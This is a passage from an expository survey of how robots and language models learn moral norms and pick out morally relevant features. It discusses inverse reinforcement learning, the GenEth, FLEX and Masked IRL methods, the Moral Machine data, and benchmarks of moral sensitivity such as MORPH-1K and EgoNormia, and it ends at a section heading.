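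A preference for short formulas, like the one in Kasenberg and Scheutz's program, favours whichever norm is shorter to write in the robot's starting vocabulary. If the robot has the propositions *saysYes* and *saysNo* and another for the date, the second norm needs a longer formula than the ordinary one. But suppose its basic propositions are *yesish* and *noish*, where a patient is *noish* if he says no before New Year's Day or yes from then on. The second norm is then shorter, because the ordinary norm has to be written as "*yesish* before New Year's Day and *noish* afterwards".

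Goodman's own answer was that we should trust the terms that people have often used successfully in past predictions. He called such terms "entrenched", and they include "green" but not "grue". But entrenchment depends on the history of a language, which the recordings of the nurses don't contain.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values.

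Goodman's puzzle shows that the preference for *saysYes* over *yesish* has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour the norm is supposed to explain. It could come from the way a network is built, from other tasks the network has learned or from the language people use, so the puzzle doesn't show that somebody must write the vocabulary by hand.

The *yesish* problem is also more extreme than those a robot normally faces. If nurses touch only patients whose eyes are open, the robot may confuse open eyes with agreement, but a recording of a patient refusing with his eyes open would correct the mistake. No recording from this year can rule out *yesish*. Most practical difficulties resemble the confusion over open eyes, and better data can reduce them.

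### Grouping and splitting states

Arnold and colleagues remark that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would need outside help to group states that are morally alike and to separate states that look the same but have different histories. They were discussing norms that depend on the past, but the point applies more widely.

A rule either permits or forbids touching in each of the toy ward's 12 states, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. Suppose the recordings show clearly what nurses do in eight of the states. Touching could still be permitted or forbidden in each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are consistent with the recordings. To choose among them, the learner needs some view about which of the remaining four states resemble the first eight in morally relevant ways.

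IRL does contain such a view, because its features determine which states count as similar. In that sense, Arnold and colleagues are right that the grouping comes from outside. However, observed behaviour can determine part of the grouping. If nurses always treat two observed states alike, a program can group them, as Shehab and colleagues' program did with the cells of a grid. If nurses act differently in what the robot records as a single state, this suggests the state needs splitting, though it doesn't show whether the hidden difference is a refusal, a diagnosis or a change of shift.

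Arnold and colleagues add that an agent that had seen the right action in every state might know what to do without knowing why. Not knowing the reason hardly affects its behaviour as long as the states stay the same. But when a new kind of state appears, the reason for the old action determines whether the new state should be treated like the old ones.

### Adding features as cases demand them

In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented a program designed on the assumption that its list of morally relevant features would be incomplete. The program starts with no features. An ethicist describes a case with two possible actions and decides which is better. She then names the features that matter and gives each action an integer for each feature, showing how far the action satisfies or violates the corresponding duty.

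The program subtracts one action's numbers from the other's. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples, to look for a principle that covers all the cases so far. The principle consists of one or more sets of minimum differences. One action is better than another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one set.

An ethicist may have to add to the list of features when a new case arises. Suppose a patient refuses a wash that he needs. Washing him scores +1 for his health and −1 for respecting his wishes, and leaving him alone scores −1 and +1. He is clear-headed, so the ethicist decides that the nurse should leave him alone. The next patient also refuses, with the same scores, but he is delirious, and the ethicist decides that the nurse should wash him. No principle that uses only these scores can give both verdicts,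 because they are the same in both cases. Unless she revises one of her verdicts, the ethicist has to add a feature, such as whether the patient understands what he is refusing, or use a finer scale for an existing one.

To test the resulting principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas of application. The ethicists chose the same answer as the system in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. In 2019, with Vincent Berenz, the Andersons used a principle derived from cases to choose the actions of a robot that cares for elderly people.

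The 88% shows that the principles usually lead to acceptable verdicts once the relevant features of a case are known. People supplied those features, so the figure doesn't measure how well anyone can find them. The method for noticing gaps also depends on which cases people think of. An ethicist who described only clear-headed patients would never run into the contradiction, and GenEth would apply her principle to a delirious patient without detecting the gap.

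### Finding the features a model lacks

In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used a large data set to find the gaps. It was part of the Moral Machine data, which contain about 40 million decisions from an online game. In each round, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses which of two groups will die. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs.

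The model is meant to be simple enough to understand. It gives each group a value, based on who is in it and on principles such as a preference for people who are crossing legally. It predicts that the greater the difference between the two values, the more likely players are to save the group with the higher value. To improve such a model, researchers traditionally look at its largest errors and ask what it is missing.

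In a data set like this, many of the largest errors are due to chance. Suppose players in general would split evenly on a dilemma, but only four have seen it. All four will agree one time in eight, and a model that correctly predicts an even split will then look badly wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions. With so much data, the network's predictions for a dilemma are closer to people's real tendencies than the few answers to that dilemma are. They then looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed most with the network. If the network could predict people's choices there and the simple model couldn't, the simple model probably lacked a feature. They worked out what the missing feature might be, added it and repeated the procedure.

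Adding principles about how the groups differ as groups, for example when one is young and the other old, or one male and the other female, improved the model. Separate experiments also confirmed three more specific effects. People's preference for humans over animals is weaker if the human is a criminal. Crossing illegally counts less against children than against adults. The third effect is an asymmetry in how people assign responsibility.

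The effect for children is a good example of what Dancy means by variable relevance, since the same offence matters more in one case than in another. It also illustrates the generalists' reply, because adding one term to a finite model was enough to describe it.

One limit of the study as a way of finding morally relevant features is that it finds whatever predicts people's judgements, which may not be what ought to matter. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had ruled that any distinction by personal features such as age or sex is strictly prohibited in unavoidable accidents. The study's model predicted people's judgements more accurately when it included these features. Deciding whether such a feature belongs on a robot's list requires a further moral judgement.

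The other is that the network could only combine the information it received. Its 42 inputs were the number of characters of each type on each side, the side the car was heading for and the state of the crossing signal. The game's designers had chosen all of these. If players also cared about whether the passengers had agreed to the risk, no comparison between the two models could have revealed it, because the game contained no information about it.

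Peterson, Agrawal, Griffiths and others later combined large data sets and machine learning in a 2021 study of how people choose between gambles, where researchers can state everything relevant as amounts and probabilities. They can rarely do this for moral situations. Language models can take a description in ordinary words instead of 42 fixed inputs, and researchers have begun to test the models' moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.

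## Learning the features instead of choosing them

A neural network helped Agrawal and colleagues find features that their simple model lacked, but they still had to work out what those features were and name them. Robotics researchers have tried to automate more of this work. Their methods differ mainly in what a person still supplies: demonstrations alone, lessons about one feature at a time, or remarks in ordinary language.

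### Features built from demonstrations

In 2010, Levine, Popović and Koltun published a method that constructs features while it learns the reward. Designers supply a long list of simple components, and the program combines those that help explain the demonstrations. On the ward, the components might include "the patient made a sound" and "the patient's head moved down". If nurses touch patients mostly when both are true, the program can combine them into a rough feature for agreement.

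Five years later, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replaced the weighted sum in the maximum entropy model with a neural network, an approach called deep inverse reinforcement learning, or deep IRL. The network can build its own features, but Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that without many demonstrations, it relies on irrelevant details that happen to accompany the demonstrator's choices.

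Such coincidences multiply quickly when the network can combine facts. Suppose the robot has ten recordings, and its input contains 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, each as random as a coin toss. Each fact has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the nurse's choice to touch or not in all ten recordings, so on average about one of the 1,000 does. If the network can also build features such as "exactly one of these two facts is true", there are 499,500 possible pairs, and on average about 490 of them match. With twenty recordings, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.5.

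So with a richer set of features, more wrong explanations fit the same data. Additional data soon eliminates the ones that fit by chance, but not those based on facts, such as open eyes, that accompany agreement for a reason.

### Features taught one at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let a person teach the robot each missing feature separately. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person holds its hand over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the feature is weak, without having to give any numbers. The robot then trains a network whose output should fall along the path. A path of 20 positions gives 190 pairs of positions, each ranked by which has more of the feature, so a few paths provide a lot of training data. After that, the robot only has to learn a weight for the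 new feature.

The teacher has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it by moving the arm. Consent would be difficult to demonstrate this way, because no movement of the arm leads gradually from a patient who agrees to one who refuses. She could instead compare recordings of two nurses and say which one showed more respect for the patient's wishes.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the things they teach values, but mathematically each value is a learned feature with a name. For each pair of trajectories τ and τ′, an expert gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better τ fits the value. The program looks for a reward function R such that

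y = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total. If one recording scores 2 for respecting the patient's wishes and the other scores 1, then y is about 0.73. In a second step, the program uses IRL to infer how much weight each agent gives to each value.

They tested the method on simulated agents. In one test, firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and the learned rewards correctly predicted over 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced every driver's routes but didn't always recover the weights behind them. One driver gave the three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, while the program inferred about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to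 save time, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. The corridor example had the same problem.

The method assumes that someone has named the values, that the agents roughly agree on what they mean, that experts can supply the comparisons, and that each state is described in terms of features. In the road network, the program's only inputs were fuel use, travel time and a measure of discomfort, and the designers had defined each value as one of the three, so the program only had to pick the right input to learn what sustainability meant. In the firefighter test, none of the listed features shows whether the occupants want to leave the building, so the program could not have learned a value that depends on their consent, however many comparisons it was given.

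Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to whole groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts the agents into clusters, each with its own weights for those values. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights. It usually found four clusters, which on average predicted 97% of the agents' preferences. In a second simulation, where a car has to trade off reaching its destination against safety and comfort, the clusters predicted 91% of preferences. The learned meaning of comfort agreed with the agents' judgements in only 75% of comparisons, even though the designers had given every agent the same meaning.

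Both this program and the one in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. That assumption may be wrong on a ward, where two nurses may care equally about autonomy but disagree about whether a nod counts as consent. Different weights can't represent their disagreement, because it is about the feature itself.

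### Features from a language model

Goodman's advice to trust terms with a long record of successful use suggests a reason to involve language models, which learn from text that contains much of this record. A model asked for a feature is therefore very unlikely to propose *yesish*. For the same reason, it may miss a feature that matters in one community but that few people have written about.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a program called FLEX, which edits a robot's features when a person corrects the robot in ordinary words. It has a separate repair for each of three faults:

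| Fault in the set of features | Example on the ward | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Nothing records whether a patient refuses | Add a feature for refusal |
| Over-specified | The robot tracks the colour of the curtains | Mask the feature, so that the robot ignores it |
| Wrongly abstracted | The robot tracks refusals only by the patient in bed 4 | Generalise the feature to every patient |

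FLEX uses language to decide which features matter and demonstrations to decide how much each one matters, because neither input is enough alone. A demonstration in which the robot steers around a laptop fits many sets of features, since the person may care about this laptop, about all electronic devices or about staying near the edge of the table. The remark "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies the object and suggests the reason, but it doesn't indicate how long a detour is worthwhile.

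This division works less well for norms, because people often express a norm's strength in words. "Never touch a patient who has refused" identifies a feature and implies that it should outweigh almost everything else. FLEX would take the feature from this sentence but estimate its weight from demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that the program ignores information about strength in instructions such as "Stay even further away from the laptop".

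After each correction, the language model GPT-4o checks whether the existing features can account for it. If they can't, the model names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It then infers the purpose of the correction, broadens any features that serve the same purpose, and checks whether each feature is still relevant. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL and shows its new behaviour, which the person can correct again.

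The first test used small grids. In one of them, the robot had to learn to avoid hot appliances after the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

| Method | Only an addition needed | Only a generalisation needed | Only a mask needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and masks features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
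| Asks the language model for a new set in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three repairs, so it is not surprising that FLEX beat methods with only one of them. The comparison with the one-step method is more informative, because that method could in principle have made all the same changes. In separate trials, the language model made mistakes in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of masks. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one mistake.

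The second test was a series of five corrections to a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm carries coffee past various objects. At the fourth stage, a phone lies in the same place as the laptop, so a robot that has learned to avoid only laptops avoids the phone too, and the person sees nothing wrong. The person can see the fault only at the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone. FLEX then broadens its feature from laptops to electronic devices. Across three such tasks, it learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

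Twelve people then typed their own corrections while they watched a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher on three of five scales than the method that only adds features, and higher on one scale than the method that only masks them. The researchers also combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the series. Nobody corrected the physical arm while it was moving, because some of the other methods made it move erratically and the researchers kept participants away for safety.

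FLEX also depends on being given a list of properties for each object. It can generalise from laptops to phones because both lists include "electronic". To generalise from one patient's refusal to other patients' refusals, it would need a property such as "has refused" for each patient, and somebody or something would have to keep that property up to date.

### Masks that the robot can overrule

When the language model judges a feature irrelevant, FLEX removes it completely. Hwang and colleagues show how risky this can be if the judgement is wrong. In their task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. A hard mask then sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. Masked IRL uses a soft mask, which keeps them but adds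 a penalty for each state s in training:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, mⱼ is 1 if the model marked number j as relevant and 0 if not, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to number j. Training therefore penalises the network if its reward depends on a number marked irrelevant, but the network can still learn to use that number if the demonstrations strongly suggest that it matters.

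Hard and soft masks both worked well when the researchers supplied correct ones. When the language model produced the masks, the hard version did poorly but the soft version still worked well. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times less data than a network that received the instruction without a mask, and outperformed it by up to 15%. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a physical arm, where the trajectories Masked IRL chose fell short of the best available reward by 45% less than the unmasked network's did.

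Some instructions were vague, such as "Stay away". For these, a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant, and was right 76% of the time. With these clarifications, the share of selected numbers that were relevant rose from 53% to 71%, but the share of relevant numbers that were selected fell from 91% to 88%. This is a good trade-off for a task involving a mug on a table, but on a ward, dropping the one number that records a refusal would be much worse than keeping ten irrelevant ones.

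Masks also can't add information. The 19 numbers give only positions and the orientation of the robot's hand, so no instruction could make this robot take account of consent.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the entire reward, including the features, as a program. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) give a model examples of expert and random behaviour. The model writes several Python functions that should return high values for the expert's states and low values for the random ones. A search then repeatedly selects one of the better functions, shows the model some states that the function scores wrongly, and prompts it for an improved version. In some tests, the researchers also train an agent on the best function so far and add its behaviour to the negative examples.

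Eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE to produce reward functions that ranked every expert state above every other state in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with coloured balls, boxes and doors. An agent trained on GRACE's reward opened two doors in 100% of attempts, compared with 37% for GAIL, an older method that trained a neural network on 2,000 demonstrations. On a mixture of tasks, GRACE's agent succeeded in 92% of attempts and GAIL's in 31%, while an agent given the true reward reached 95%.

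These figures overstate the benefit of code, because the two methods had different inputs. GRACE's functions read an array with the type, colour and condition of the object in each cell, while GAIL's network took images as input. So the simulator had already identified the objects for GRACE. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are better suited to raw images. GRACE also did worse than GAIL with 200 demonstrations at controlling a simulated humanoid body, perhaps because the language model handled long lists of numbers poorly.

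Writing learned features as code largely answers the objection that nobody can read them. If a line subtracts 5 whenever a nurse touches a patient without a recorded yes, a reviewer can find it, question it and change it. But the reviewer also needs to check how the program detects a yes.

### Robots that ask

FLEX relies on a person to notice that something is wrong, whereas the program in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for neglected features itself. It uses the fact that people who pay attention to a feature tend to keep it steady. If a nurse passes a drip stand at distances of 50, 52 and 49 cm in three demonstrations, she is probably watching the distance. If the distances are 20, 90 and 55 cm, either she doesn't care about the distance or she isn't paying attention to it.

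To learn how much variation is normal, the program simulates demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature. It then uses Bayes' theorem to find the set of features that the person most likely neglected, and gives them a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person then gives more demonstrations that take those features into account. When the program learns the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the neglected features. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally worked better than asking about randomly chosen features.

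Twelve people also taught a physical arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised its normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When the researchers weighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

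Still, the explanation justifies the weighting, because it establishes what people were trying to show. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find neglected features in real demonstrations. Participants did not find the explanations less demanding than the alternatives and did not clearly prefer them.

The program starts from a list of candidate features. When some may be irrelevant, it uses a language model to select the ones a typical person would consider necessary. This avoids pointless questions about forks and apples. But if a ward has an unusual rule, such as leaving a certain chair free for a bereaved family, the model might well discard the feature that rule depends on before the robot could ask about it.

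### Learned propositions and wrong labels

Norm inference could also use learned propositions and labels, like those in work by Parac, Ardon and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues. But learned labels are sometimes wrong, and the effect on the inferred norm depends on the kind of error.

Random errors are mainly a problem for methods that consider only formulas satisfied by every example. Suppose nurses touch patients 30 times, always after a yes, and the robot misses one yes in ten. The probability that it hears all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so such a method will almost certainly reject the true norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random behaviour tolerates these errors better, since about three apparent violations in 30 are still far fewer than a random agent would commit.

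Errors that affect one group of patients are more dangerous. Say the recordings contain 100 touches, all after a yes, and 20 of these patients have slurred speech after a stroke. The robot recognises every clear yes but only 40% of the slurred ones. According to its labels, nurses touched 12 patients without agreement, all of them with slurred speech. A strict program will reject the true norm, but it can accept this one, where ∨ means "or":

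**G**((**X** *touched*) → (*saysYes* ∨ *slurredSpeech*))

A robot that follows this norm may touch patients with slurred speech even if they refuse. More recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for the exception.

The comparison with random behaviour also helps here. Suppose a patient has just said yes at one moment in five. According to the labels, 100 random touches spread over the same patients would violate the true norm about 82 times and the norm with the exception 64 times. The nurses appear to violate the true norm 12 times and the norm with the exception 0 times. Without discounting, the true norm scores 12 − 82 = −70 and the norm with the exception scores 0 − 64 = −64. Lower is better, so the true norm has the better score. But a robot that applies the true norm with the same faulty labels will refuse to touch 60% of the patients with slurred speech who have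 agreed, and some of them will go without care.

Soft masks may offer a remedy, although Hwang and colleagues did not test them on logical norms. A program could let strong evidence from behaviour override a label instead of treating each label as certain. It would then need to distinguish a misheard yes from a refusal that the nurse ignored.

### Who decides what matters

All these methods move decisions about features away from the designer, but the features still depend on the data and on people's choices. In deep IRL, the choice of input and recordings determines which features the network can learn. With language models, the features depend partly on what people have written about, and in FLEX also on what the person correcting the robot notices and mentions. One improvement is that a nurse who sees the robot make a mistake can name a feature that no designer anticipated.

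There is little evidence about how well this works for moral norms. Most tests concern household tasks, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop, or navigation or games. Some robot tests include a person, but only as a position for the arm to approach or avoid, and this person can't give or refuse permission. The simulated firefighters come closer to a moral problem, but the designers wrote the firefighters' values as numerical rewards.

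The FLEX study also made correction easier than it would be on a ward. The researchers had decided what the robot should take into account, and participants could watch the desired behaviour next to the robot's own. A nurse has no recording of the desired behaviour. If she has grown used to overriding a confused patient's refusals, she will see nothing to correct when the robot does the same. The patient might object, but that would correct the robot only if it accepted corrections from patients as well as staff, and its designers would then have to decide whose correction counts when they disagree.

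## Whether language models pick out the morally relevant features

Suppose a patient refuses a wash, and the night nurse noted that he called her by his late wife's name. The robot has no proposition for delirium, because its designers didn't think of it. From her notes, a language model might identify the possibility that the patient doesn't understand what he is refusing. The robot could then add a proposition for this and check it for other patients. If language models can do this reliably in unfamiliar situations, designers no longer have to foresee every fact that matters.

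Language models already have words for almost everything people care about, so of the four senses in which a fact can be available, having a term for it is the easiest to satisfy. It is harder for models to pick out the relevant facts when nobody has marked them as relevant.

### Stories that mark what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of moral reasoning don't test whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features, because the people who write the test stories have already done so. A writer keeps the facts that clearly matter and drops distractions such as the weather. Words like "steal" and "lie" already imply a judgement, and a closing question usually spells out the dilemma. Readers also assume that the details in a story are there for a reason. In one published story, a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two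 patients, a young child and an elderly person. The story also states that the child has a longer life ahead and that the elderly person's family may depend on them, which leaves few relevant features for a model to identify.

Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities by asking each respondent to name up to five morally relevant features of a story, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each matters, decide what to do, and say what further information might be relevant.

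In the first experiment, six language models and 22 lay people responded to 12 published stories, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each story. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers on each of the five abilities. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate a score β for each system from these comparisons, with the lay answers fixed at 0. The odds that an assessor prefers a system's answer to the lay answer are e^β, so a score of 0.33 means odds of 1.39 to 1, or a 58% chance.

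The second experiment started from unpublished stories, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12 stories. In one, Ethan visits a home that wants to adopt a cat. The children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him, but the story never mentions neglect. It also includes irrelevant details such as rain, a passing train and barking dogs. Ethan reports what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. In another story, Julian has just read a book about the intelligence of octopuses when his grandmother proudly serves him one at her birthday dinner.

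This time there were 586 assessors, and professional philosophers answered as well. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features, with the chance of beating the lay answer in brackets:

| | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
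| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five abilities. In the second, Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features (−0.34 and −0.17). No system differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at saying what else one would need to know. So the models mainly had trouble finding and weighting the features, and much less trouble reasoning from them.

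Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but how much of the reversal the irrelevant details caused is unclear. The two experiments used different stories, and different lay people wrote the answers that define the zero point, so a model's score could have fallen because the human answers were better. The assessors were also lay people, which may be why the philosophers gained no advantage. If most assessors overlook a subtle feature, an answer that names it may win no votes.

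### Stability under distraction

Showing a model the same story with and without irrelevant details isolates their effect more cleanly. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, did this with a benchmark called MORPH-1K, which needs neither human answers nor a second language model as a judge. If the added details are morally irrelevant, a model that is sensitive to morally relevant features should list the same features both times.

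GPT-5.4 wrote the stories, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them. The stories cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the opposite of each. These ten themes, used singly or in pairs from different foundations, give 50 combinations, which the researchers spread across personal, professional, institutional and out-group settings.

In one story, a family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, while her father thinks the ritual binds the family together. There were three kinds of distraction:

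- a short, unrelated passage before the story, which could be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant
- irrelevant details within the story, such as a ticking clock and creaking chairs
- an unrelated earlier conversation with a user

The three versions of the passage bring the total to five conditions. Two experts checked 30 of the stories with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But one addition, that Anika is a nurse, is debatable because it might well affect who should care for her relatives.

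Eight models listed the relevant features of each version three times, and the researchers merged the three lists. An embedding model then turned each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. For two lists A and B, the score is

s(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b)

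where the sum runs over the features a in A, and the maximum is over the features b in B. In other words, the program finds the closest match for every feature in one list and averages the results. It does this in both directions.

Even unrelated moral stories produce somewhat similar lists, so Kilov and colleagues needed to know what score to expect by default. They formed 500 random pairs of stories with different settings and themes and calculated how similar each model's lists for the two stories in a pair were on average. This average is the model's floor:

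| Model | Floor | Average score under distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.853 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.834 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.803 |

Every model stayed well above its floor in all five conditions. By contrast, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. Kilov and colleagues conclude that distractions mostly affect how finely a model divides up its answer, not what the answer means. They acknowledge that the changes in number could also reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

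A high average similarity can hide the loss of a decisive feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean story, including a patient's refusal. For the distracting version, it lists the other nine again, each with a similarity of 0.88, but omits the refusal, whose closest match has a similarity of only 0.60. The score is (9 × 0.88 + 0.60)/10 = 0.85, about as high as the best models achieved, even though the missing fact should decide the case. Exceeding the floor is also weak evidence, because it only shows that two lists are more alike than lists about unrelated stories. A stricter test would compare their similarity with that between two sets of answers to the same clean story.

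### Why the results differ

MORPH-1K tests newer models at a high reasoning effort, so part of the difference may be real progress. But the two papers also test different things.

The MORPH-1K stories are deliberately rich in moral vocabulary. The researchers rejected any story with fewer moral than non-moral words by a dictionary measure, and prioritised the clearest examples of each theme. Anika's story includes sentences stating that the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work, and that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation. The added noise doesn't remove these sentences, so a model can do well by ignoring the clock and repeating what the story already marks as important. In Ethan's story, though, the model has to infer that thin children and a boss who wants silence may be signs of something serious. MORPH-1K mostly tests whether models can ignore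 irrelevant details, which is only half of moral sensitivity.

The measures also differ. Assessors in the 2025 experiments judged whether one answer was better than another, while MORPH-1K compares a model's answer only with its own earlier answer. A model that overlooks a patient's refusal in both versions of a story therefore counts as stable. Kilov and colleagues recognise that stability isn't correctness, and cite earlier studies to show that language models do well on clean stories. Those studies mostly used other models and other stories, so Kilov and colleagues are assuming that the eight models' original lists were good.

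Naming a feature also differs from giving it weight. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), the source of MORPH-1K's unrelated passages, looked at models' choices instead. Even in dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by about 30 percentage points on average. Yet when models explained their verdicts on longer everyday conflicts, the moral values they mentioned did not vary significantly with the passage. A model may thus cite the same considerations and still decide differently. Shaw and colleagues tested mostly small models, and the effects on the largest, GPT-4.1, were smaller.

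### From stories to scenes

All the stories in both of Kilov's papers share a further limitation, which is that somebody has already put the scene into words. Even when the writer hides the thin children among trains and dogs, they are in the text because the writer noticed them. A robot on a ward gets camera images, which contain countless facts that nobody has selected.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same dilemmas as text, as images, and as captions the model had written from the image. In some dilemmas, the model could sacrifice some people to save others. With text, the probability that Llama 3.2 90B would choose the sacrifice rose from 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of how many people would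 die or be saved. The images included the written dilemma, which the models could read, so they didn't lack information. With captions, most models behaved much as they did with text.

This suggests that a robot should describe a scene in words before judging it, but that works only if the description keeps the morally relevant details. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,853 questions about first-person videos, for example of a hiker whose companion is stuck in mud. The models had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. GPT-4o got both right in 39.8% of cases when it saw the video. It scored 21.0% when it had only another model's detailed description, hardly better than the 17.7% it scored with neither video nor description. The best model scored 53.7% and people scored 92.4%, though these models are now old.

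Models can also detect and mention a relevant fact without using it. In *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), people rated how acceptable various actions were in a pictured situation and said whether their judgement depended on the text, the picture or both. In one example, somebody accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. This sounds risky, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight.

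When two actions shared a picture and people clearly preferred one, six models ordered them correctly only 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Individual people agreed with the other raters 72% of the time. Where people had relied on the picture, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations for their ratings rested on the text alone or had no clear basis. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest figure, and it almost never invented visual details. Park and colleagues used a program to classify the explanations, and human checkers agreed with it in only 71.5% of cases, so the percentages for explanations are rough.

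The gap between text and pictures appears even with very familiar norms. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as knocking and queueing, first as text and then as comic strips. The questions covered what the norm was, whether someone broke it, and whether anyone praised or scolded them. The two best models answered over 96% of the questions correctly from text, but the models did worse with the comics. A robot that learns norms from sanctions would have to recognise scolding by sight.

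### Acting on what the scene shows

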